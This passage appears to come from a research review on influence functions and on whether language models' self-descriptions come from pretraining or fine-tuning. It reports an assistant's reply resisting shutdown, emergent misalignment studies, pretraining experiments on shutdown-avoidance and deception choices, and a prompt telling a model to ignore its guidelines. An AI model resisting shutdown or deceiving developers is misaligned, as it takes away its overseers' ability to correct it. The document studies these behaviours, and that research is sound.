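The retraining results make it more credible that documents can support an answer they don't contain, as Ruis and colleagues claim. Dai and colleagues confirmed this for grammar by removing sentences that support an answer without containing it. The slope functions are a plausible example in mathematics, but nobody has removed them and retrained. The grammar evidence also comes from groups of 60,000 sentences, while the scan found only 20 different slope documents.

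The low shares for facts do little to weaken the claim that models don't retrieve their reasoning answers. A method that overlooks sentences stating a fact could also overlook documents containing a calculation, but Ruis and colleagues looked for a single answer anywhere in the top 500 documents, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues counted how many of the top ten sentences were relevant. Even a share of 19 per cent means about two relevant sentences in an average top ten. If scores behave similarly in larger models, a search of 500 documents should usually find the answer when the model depends on it and the sample includes it.

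These tests make the correlations between slope queries look like weaker evidence of a shared procedure, because the correlations may also reflect layout. Sindlinger et al., Kowal et al. and Coalson et al. all found that scores for a plain completion respond to features other than the one of interest, and that a better-defined target helps. For slopes, researchers could score the difference between a correct solution and an incorrect one that has the same layout but divides the change in x by the change in y. A correlation that remained after this subtraction would be much better evidence of a shared procedure.

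In the largest model, the documents influential for the shutdown reply were related to it in theme, which suggests that the assistant did not copy the reply from a single passage. A separate test supports this. Grosse and colleagues scanned for six famous passages, including the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and the top documents always contained the exact words. A similar scan would probably have found a passage that the assistant had copied.

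The thematic match is a less certain explanation for the desire to survive. The reply is about being an AI and continuing to exist, so science fiction could score highly because it shares that subject, whether or not the model learned from it to object to being shut down. Comparing the reply's influence scores with those for an otherwise similar reply that consents to shutdown would help separate the effect of the subject from that of the refusal. Training a model without such stories would also help, but none of the experiments above removed them.

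## What the calculations assume about fine-tuning

An influence score combines a query gradient, a curvature matrix and a document gradient. When training has two stages, researchers must choose which version of the model supplies each of them, and the two large studies chose differently:

| | Grosse and colleagues | Ruis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the completion | For conversations such as the shutdown request, a fine-tuned assistant larger than any scanned model | The fine-tuned 7B or 35B model |
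| Query gradient | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
| Curvature | Base model | Base model |
| Document gradients | Base model | Base model |

### Scores for a base model

Grosse and colleagues gave their base models the text of each conversation, with labels marking who was speaking. The scores estimate which documents raise the probability that a base model would continue the text with the assistant's exact words. Every term in the formula comes from the same model, so the calculation needs no assumption about fine-tuning. However, the scores apply only to the range of responses the base model could produce before fine-tuning, not to why the assistant gives one of them rather than another.

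The early version of the assistant that refused shutdown also role-played a misaligned AI in many other situations, and it often added a disclaimer that the behaviour was unrealistic or unethical. A scan of the base model can find pretraining text about dangerous AI that influenced such role-play, but if the disclaimers came from fine-tuning, the scan can't show that.

A later calculation also couldn't extend these scores to the assistant itself. The assistant was larger than the base models, so its parameters don't correspond to theirs, and a shift in one set of parameters can't be translated into a shift in the other.

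Grosse and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for leaving fine-tuning out. The fine-tuning dataset is small compared with the number of parameters, so many parameter settings fit it equally well. The settings that training reaches depend on the optimiser and the starting point, which contains everything the model learned in pretraining. Current influence functions don't model this dependence.

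### The missing factor in scores for a fine-tuned model

The fine-tuned models that Ruis and colleagues used had received only supervised fine-tuning. Cohere also released a version of the 35-billion-parameter model with further training, but the study didn't include it.

Their query gradient shows which changes to the fine-tuned parameters would make a solution more likely. The rest of the formula estimates how an extra document would shift the base parameters. Joining the two requires a further quantity, which is how much the fine-tuned parameters would change if fine-tuning started from slightly different base parameters. By the chain rule, the full score is:

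influence of z on f = −∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ M (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_base), where M = dθ_ft/dθ_base

M is a matrix that converts a shift before fine-tuning into the shift that remains afterwards. Ruis and colleagues leave M out. They assume that the EK-FAC for the fine-tuning phase "is the identity", which amounts to assuming that fine-tuning leaves every shift unchanged.

A model with one parameter shows what can go wrong. Let p be its value after pretraining and t the value that fits the fine-tuning data best. Suppose that fine-tuning picks the x that minimises:

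(a/2)(x − t)² + (m/2)(x − p)²

Here a is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, and m is the strength of the pull towards the pretrained value. Setting the slope to zero gives a(x − t) + m(x − p) = 0, so:

x = (at + mp)/(a + m) and dx/dp = m/(a + m)

If a = 0, the fine-tuning data has no effect on this parameter, so the factor is 1 and the assumption holds. If a = 9m, the factor is 0.1. For example, with m = 1, a = 9, t = 10 and p = 2, the parameter ends fine-tuning at 9.2. An extra pretraining document that raised p from 2 to 2.5 would raise that endpoint only to 9.25. A calculation without the factor would give a shift of 0.5 instead of 0.05, overstating the document's effect tenfold.

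Chen, Si and colleagues derived the general version of this result in *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020). They noticed that without the pull towards p, the pretrained model might not matter, because if the fine-tuning loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, every starting point leads to the same final model. Real fine-tuning usually ends close to where it began, so they added the pull to represent this. With many parameters, M becomes m(H_ft + mI)⁻¹, where H_ft is the curvature matrix of the fine-tuning loss.

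Developers don't normally include such a pull, so nobody can look up a value for m. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar factor from the training steps themselves. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a small difference between two runs in a given direction by 1 − ησ, where η is the learning rate and σ is the curvature in that direction. After K steps, about exp(−ηKσ) of the difference remains. If ηK is 0.01, 90 per cent of a shift remains in a direction with curvature 10, but less than 1 per cent remains where the curvature is 500. Fine-tuning therefore erases shifts in directions that strongly affect its own loss and preserves the others.

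### How fine-tuning can reorder documents

If M shrank every shift by the same proportion, the scores would be too large but the ranking would be correct. The ranking is wrong when the proportion depends on the direction of the shift.

In the two-parameter example used earlier to explain the formula, the query gradient was (2, 1). Document A moved the parameters by (0.2, 0) and document B by (0, 1.5). Now suppose that fine-tuning preserves 90 per cent of a shift in the first parameter and 10 per cent of a shift in the second:

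| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the base model | (0.2, 0) | (0, 1.5) |
| Score without the factor | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Shift left after fine-tuning | (0.18, 0) | (0, 0.15) |
| Score with the factor | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Including the factor moves A ahead of B into first place. It can also change the sign of a score. Without the factor, a document that shifts the parameters by (0.2, −0.3) has a score of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If fine-tuning preserves 10 per cent of the first component and 90 per cent of the second, the score becomes 0.04 − 0.27 = −0.23, so a document that seemed to support the answer works against it.

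This also affects comparisons between queries. Ruis and colleagues found less influence per nat for reasoning than for facts. If fine-tuning on worked solutions creates high curvature in the directions that matter for arithmetic, the correct totals for reasoning would be lower still. If fine-tuning does more to constrain how the model states facts, the gap would shrink. The correlations between slope queries could also change, since they seem to partly reflect the layout of the solutions, which the model learns from example conversations. The scan of OLMo3-7B by Matlin and colleagues relies on the same assumption, since it mixes gradients from the two stages in the same way.

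### Whether the assumption is reasonable

One argument for ignoring M is that fine-tuning changes the parameters very little. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two fine-tuned models, with 560 million and about 3 billion parameters, to their base models. Fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8 per cent of the length of the original weight vector.

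However, the factor can be far below 1 even when fine-tuning moves the parameters only a small distance. In the one-parameter example, keep a = 9 and m = 1, but let the best value for the fine-tuning data be 2.1, close to the pretrained value of 2. Fine-tuning then ends at 2.09, a change of only 4.5 per cent, and the factor is still 0.1. The parameter barely moved because pretraining had already put it near 2.1. If pretraining had put it elsewhere, fine-tuning would have moved it most of the way to 2.1.

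Ruis and colleagues defend their choice on other grounds. They say supervised fine-tuning aims to make models more aligned and better at following instructions, and mainly enhances capabilities the models already have. They cite three papers from 2024 for this, including one by Prakash and colleagues on how models track entities in a text.

This defence is plausible for arithmetic. A model that can subtract and divide after pretraining doesn't need to learn either from fine-tuning, and it could have learned them from text like the slope functions and textbook formulas in the rankings. The defence is weaker for the sentences around the calculation. "Let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses" sounds like an assistant addressing a user, and the model may have picked up that manner from example conversations in fine-tuning. Both the arithmetic and the surrounding sentences count towards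 the score, because the completion is the whole solution.

Even for the calculation itself, the defence doesn't establish that M is the identity. Fine-tuning data can also exercise a capability that originated in pretraining, and the fine-tuning loss then has high curvature in the relevant directions. The documents that taught the model to subtract would still be the origin of the skill, but adding another copy of any of them would make little difference to the fine-tuned model.

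The defence is much weaker for self-descriptions. Every example conversation shows the model how an assistant speaks, and annotators who compare replies about shutdown or feelings are judging the self-description directly. Grosse and colleagues say that the safety and usefulness of assistants depend crucially on fine-tuning from human preferences. Pretraining may still supply the vocabulary and the characters, but a base model could produce both a reply that claims to enjoy living and one that doesn't, and fine-tuning is meant to change which of them the assistant gives. Leaving out M would therefore make a scan of self-descriptions harder to trust than a scan of arithmetic.

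### Following influence through both stages

Some methods do include the missing factor, which is the fraction of a document's effect that survives later training. One of them, Source, by Bae and colleagues, divides training into segments and multiplies the document's effect by this fraction for each later segment. Ordinary influence functions can't do this, even if the pretraining and fine-tuning data are pooled into one set. The formula then assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, but fine-tuning may have made the model worse at predicting its pretraining text. Bae and colleagues tested Source on models of up to 120 million parameters, and their two-stage tests used only images. In one, a network learned to recognise digits rotated by four angles and then trained on digits rotated by a fifth. Source predicted the effect of removing first-stage images better than methods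 that pooled the stages.

Bao and colleagues applied a two-stage formula to language models, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature of both stages. They tested how well it found sentences that state a fact, using the 560-million-parameter model. It did better than a calculation based on the fine-tuned model alone when damping was low, but the difference nearly disappeared when damping was high. This shows that the treatment of fine-tuning can affect a ranking. The result doesn't measure the error in the scan by Ruis and colleagues, because none of the alternatives tested keeps the curvature of pretraining while ignoring that of fine-tuning. The test also measures relevance, which can differ from influence, as earlier experiments showed.

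The largest model Bao and colleagues studied was dolly-v2-3b, less than a tenth the size of the larger Command R model. When asked where fortune cookies originated, it answered China. According to the most influential Wikipedia article, the cookies are not a Chinese tradition, and a similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. Bao and colleagues had preselected candidate documents that resembled the query in meaning, so the article's topic is unsurprising, and documents on other subjects could not appear.

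Neither large scan used a two-stage method, but compute may not be the main obstacle for a model with only supervised fine-tuning. Researchers could multiply each query gradient by M once before the scan, then score the documents as usual. The document gradients, which take most of the compute, would stay the same. Researchers would also need to estimate the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Reinforcement learning is harder to include because the model trains on its own changing outputs instead of a fixed set of documents.

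### Why the rankings give no share of responsibility

Even with a correct M, neither study could show what proportion of a behaviour comes from pretraining, because neither scored any fine-tuning documents. Grosse and colleagues report, for example, that the top 1 per cent of documents accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the positive influence on their queries in the 22-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning doesn't affect those percentages, which describe how influence is distributed among the pretraining documents they scanned.

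Scoring the fine-tuning documents too would supply some of the missing information, but pretraining and fine-tuning can interact in ways that separate scores cannot represent. In an invented example, an assistant refuses to be shut down in 40 per cent of conversations. The rate would be 2 per cent without science fiction in pretraining, 2 per cent without fine-tuning on conversations, and 1 per cent without either. Removing only the fiction or only the fine-tuning therefore lowers the rate by 38 percentage points. These two effects add up to 76 points, but removing both lowers the rate by only 39.

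The answer also depends on which ingredient is added first. If the fiction comes first, it accounts for 1 point of the increase and fine-tuning for the other 38. If fine-tuning comes first, the numbers swap. Averaging over both orders would assign half of the increase to each, but that is a convention for dividing a joint effect, and it requires the refusal rates of all four models.

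## Experiments comparing pretraining and fine-tuning as sources of self-descriptions

An influence scan of pretraining text can't show how much of a behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. Researchers have therefore compared the stages directly, either by testing one model at several points during training or by changing the data for one stage and retraining.

These experiments bear on two accounts of where an assistant's self-descriptions come from. In the selection account, pretraining supplies many characters, including robots and chatbots, and fine-tuning selects which one answers the user. In the writing account, fine-tuning creates the self-description from its example conversations.

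If the selection account is right, a base model should already be able to produce the self-description in a suitable context, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant-style data should bring it out. Changes to the pretraining text should still affect the self-description after fine-tuning. If the writing account is right, the self-description should be rare in every context before fine-tuning and depend on particular fine-tuning examples. A scan of pretraining text explains much more about an assistant under the selection account, because under the writing account the most important documents are fine-tuning examples, which the scan doesn't cover.

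### One phrase across the stages of training

Šekrst gave the same test items to copies of two models saved at many points in their training. The first, Pythia-410M, is an open model with 410 million parameters, and its pretraining data predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. The second, OLMo 2 1B, has about a billion parameters, and its pretraining data includes such transcripts. Its developers released a copy after each stage of fine-tuning.

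In one test, Šekrst used the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words ("feelings", "emotions", "opinions", "access", "hands" and "data"), scaled to add up to 1. In OLMo 2, the share for "feelings" stayed at about 0.02 or below from the first billion tokens of pretraining to the four trillionth, where it was 0.0013. After supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens, it was 0.246, roughly 200 times as high. The share for "access" fell from 0.96 to 0.24.

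The scaling makes the increase relative to the other five words, so the unscaled probability of "feelings" could have risen by more or less. The result still shows a large change in how the model tends to end the sentence.

Word counts in the training data explain much of this change. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining data. It occurs about 740 times in the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma, which Šekrst used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 1,740 times in the supervised fine-tuning data, which is about 4,000 times smaller than Dolma. In Dolma, "I don't have access" is 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings", so a base model would be expected to produce "access" more often. In the fine-tuning data, it is only 4 times as common.

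Šekrst had predicted that OLMo 2 would learn the phrase during pretraining, from transcripts on the web. That prediction failed, which is good evidence that the model learned this wording from fine-tuning. An influence scan of the pretraining data would still rank documents for the sentence, but the ranking couldn't include any of the 1,740 occurrences in the fine-tuning data.

### The chatbot inside a story

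The OLMo 2 base model could nevertheless speak as an AI when the prompt suggested that an AI was speaking. Šekrst presented ten statements, such as "I am conscious" and "I am afraid of being shut down", in five formats each, including a plain question and answer and the beginning of a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question and the chatbot starts to reply. Across all the base-model checkpoints, the speaker described itself as an AI in 765 of 40,000 continuations, and 74 per cent of those 765 were in the story format.

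This fits the selection account. The character existed before fine-tuning, but mostly as someone in a story. At the end of the main pretraining run, the base model's continuations referred to an AI in the third person about 17 times as often as they used the first person as an AI. In the released assistant, the first person was about twice as common as the third.

Removing the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, provides further support. The released assistant affirmed the ten statements in 8 per cent of its answers to plain questions with the template and 32 per cent without it, close to the base model's 30 per cent. Fine-tuning seems to have left the earlier behaviour in place and tied the new one to the template. Šekrst cautions that raw text is unfamiliar input for a model trained on chats. The labels are also crude because they come from matching words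 such as "yes" and "no", which are common in ordinary text.

When Šekrst told the released assistant to ignore its guidelines and say whether it was conscious, it said yes in 19 of 25 answers. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the same model said yes in only 3 of 25, so the later stages of fine-tuning made that answer more likely. The result is therefore probably not evidence that the instruction uncovered a hidden character or a belief left over from pretraining.

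All of these models are very small by current standards, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst doesn't claim that the results carry over to the largest systems. Model size may matter a good deal, because Grosse and colleagues found thematic links between the shutdown reply and its influential documents only in their larger models. This may mean that larger base models have a richer set of AI characters.

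### Deleting the fine-tuning examples behind a behaviour

If a behaviour comes from fine-tuning, deleting the responsible examples should remove it. Rosser and Lee tested this on OLMo 3 7B and reported the results on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They started from the model after mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected text, which here included mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. To save computation, they trained a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, 1 per cent of the model's usual supervised fine-tuning data.

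They chose seven behaviours:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

None of these is a statement by the model about itself, so the experiment bears on self-descriptions only by analogy.

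For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked the fine-tuning examples by several methods, including a classifier that reads the model's activations, another language model acting as a judge, and EK-FAC. They deleted the top 10 or 25 per cent, retrained the model, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. Targeted deletion clearly reduced only refusal. Deleting 10 per cent of the data didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though less than 0.2 per cent of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern".

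The ranking methods may be partly to blame. Rosser and Lee also tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. After training on the full mixture, 18.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers wouldn't want. Deleting a random half of the examples lowered this to 13.9 per cent. Deleting the half that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it only to 12.2 per cent, while deleting the half that the language-model judge ranked highest lowered it to zero. However, the judge's published prompt for the behaviour about feelings instructs it to ignore each document's topic and look for signs such as compliance and deference, so it may have missed the examples that validate feelings.

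Some of the other tests didn't depend on a ranking and are more convincing. When Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from all the training examples and retrained the model, it used bold type just as often. They also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. Every behaviour except refusal became more common, though bold type and the validation of feelings increased less than with the full data. When they added highly ranked refusal examples to the coding data, refusal came back.

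Rosser and Lee suggest that the model already had assistant personas after mid-training, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant data elicits them, along with all their habits. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a usable reply as an assistant 14.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent afterwards. When they considered only its usable replies, or started its reasoning with "Okay," to prompt it into the role, the model behaved more like the fine-tuned version. The difference disappeared for some behaviours, but not for refusing, using bold type or validating feelings. They do not rule out that fine-tuning teaches these behaviours through faint traces spread across all the examples.

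Even if the personas came before fine-tuning, a base model may have learned to act as an assistant from conversations that its developers selected, not only from fiction or discussions on the web. The mid-training data included Tülu 3, a collection of instruction examples that the developers reused in the fine-tuning data. When Rosser and Lee started from a version of the model without mid-training, it needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, and targeted deletion worked somewhat better.

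### Web text and misaligned personas

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of persona. They studied emergent misalignment, the general malice that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice, and produced it in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the kind of advice, 17 to 35 per cent of answers became misaligned.

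They then examined the models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. Some of the features that were stronger in the misaligned models responded to sarcasm, manipulation or requests to drop all restrictions. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, a higher share than the harmful fine-tuning had produced.

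To find out what kind of text might have formed these features, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. Like Concept Influence, the method starts from a trait inside the model instead of the wording of one reply. But it doesn't measure how training on a page would change the model.

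Vetter and colleagues state that this evidence is correlational. The four models' pretraining data isn't public, so they used pages from an open collection and don't know whether the models were trained on those pages. They also couldn't afford to pretrain models with such text added or removed. All four models had already been fine-tuned as assistants before the experiment, so although the features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, the earlier fine-tuning could have helped to form them.

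The researchers tested whether fine-tuning on the pages could cause misalignment. For three of the features, they turned the best-matching pages into conversations, keeping the human-written content. Training on these conversations produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, in a run where 32 per cent of answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers, in a run where 5 per cent were incoherent. In Gemma 3 27B, questions and answers based on the chosen pages produced up to 10.4 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 4.0 per cent for random pages with the same settings, so the content of the chosen pages contributed to the misalignment.

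Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant role. This version of the selection account would explain why the conversation format matters so much. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of text written by a language model.

### Adding and removing pretraining text about AI

More direct evidence comes from pretraining several models whose training data differ only in the text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI, including fiction about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. For others, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AI systems behave well or badly, which made up about 1 per cent of the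 data. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

The test questions describe a situation and offer two actions, one of which is misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices when the prompt tells the model that it is an AI:

| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
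|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AI added only at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AI added only at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 10 points after. Adding text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining lowered it by 36 points before and 29 after. Most of each effect therefore survived fine-tuning, as the selection account predicts.

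Adding text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining raised the rate by 6 points before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning the rate was 14 points lower than with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that knows a bad behaviour well may be easier to train out of it. If so, a document can make a misaligned reply more likely in the base model and less likely in the assistant. An influence score calculated on the base model, without accounting for fine-tuning, would then have the wrong sign for the assistant.

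Timing also mattered. Half a billion tokens about misaligned AI at the very end of base-model training raised the rate by 29 points, a much larger effect than ten times as many tokens had when spread throughout base-model training. Influence functions can't capture this difference because their scores don't depend on when a document appeared in training.

These numbers are limited evidence about self-descriptions. The models chose between two written options rather than describing themselves freely, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. They also generated the synthetic documents to match most of the test scenarios. However, adding text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent on questions with no matching documents. The safety examples in the fine-tuning data mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for toxic content,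 so examples about shutdown or deception might have overridden more of the pretraining effect.

Two sets of stories about kind and trustworthy AI characters worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. But most of the stories had low-stakes settings, so they don't test the effect of fiction in which a machine fights to survive. Such fiction could still be a cause of the shutdown reply, for which the scan turned up a lot of science fiction.

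### When fine-tuning points the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when fine-tuning contradicts the text a model was trained on earlier. Their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. After its ordinary pretraining, they trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping business, mixed with ordinary text. One version of the documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave the model general instruction training and 8,192 examples of choosing a ship's crew.

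In the first experiment, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice in every fine-tuning example, so the data didn't favour either. On new cases where they conflicted, the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the assistant chose profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 per cent.

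So the earlier text determined the outcome when fine-tuning left the choice open, but a small amount of contrary fine-tuning reversed it. Both results fit the selection account, in which pretraining makes two dispatchers possible and fine-tuning selects one. They also suggest that influential pretraining documents may be poor predictors of an assistant's conduct if its fine-tuning examples address it directly.

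The models' self-descriptions barely changed, however. In ordinary conversation, the version with 2 per cent contrary examples recalled the charter about as well as the other version and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often. The contrary examples showed choices of crew but contained no statements of preference. A self-description can therefore persist after fine-tuning has changed the behaviour it describes, and the earlier text remains a plausible source of that description.

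Baines and colleagues saw a similar split when they replaced supervised examples with reinforcement learning in another model. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning before choosing profit. They made the setting artificial so that the model couldn't rely on associations learned in ordinary pretraining, but this also means the experiment can't show how strongly a real model holds a self-description based on decades of science fiction.

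### Denials of experience and pleas against shutdown

The selection account better explains an assistant's general manner and the dispositions that fine-tuning leaves open, while the writing account better explains set phrases and refusals, which depend on identifiable fine-tuning examples. An assistant's self-description can contain both kinds of behavior, so a model's denial of feelings and its plea against shutdown may have different origins.

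The evidence suggests that models' denials of consciousness come mainly from fine-tuning. Šekrst's counts trace OLMo 2's standard wording to fine-tuning, and preference optimization then cut the rate at which the model affirmed statements such as "I am conscious" from 25 to 12 per cent when it was asked plain questions. Šekrst also describes work by Kim and colleagues, who found that safety training makes models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. Removing the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal changed this. Fine-tuning might therefore supply the wording of the denials while suppressing a broader tendency, learned from human writing in pretraining, to attribute minds to many things.

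Denials of consciousness in other assistants may have a different origin, because developers differ in what they ask models to say about themselves. Šekrst notes that Anthropic, in its published constitution for Claude, asks the model to express uncertainty about its consciousness instead of asserting or denying it.

Pleas against shutdown seem more likely to draw on pretraining. Developers have an obvious reason to put denials of feelings into example conversations, but little reason to put in pleas for survival. The science fiction in the shutdown scan also fits Šekrst's finding that a base model speaks as an AI mostly inside stories. But this inference combines results from two different sets of models. Šekrst pooled the results for "I am afraid of being shut down" with those for the other nine statements, and the corpus counts include no phrases about shutdown. Fine-tuning can also strengthen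 such pleas, as Perez and colleagues found for some forms of RLHF.

The models that Tice and colleagues released would allow a better test. Researchers could give the original shutdown request to the versions trained with and without ordinary text about AI, before and after fine-tuning, and measure how often each one's responses include an objection. They could also run influence scans on these models and check whether the scores predict the effect of the text that Tice and colleagues added or removed.
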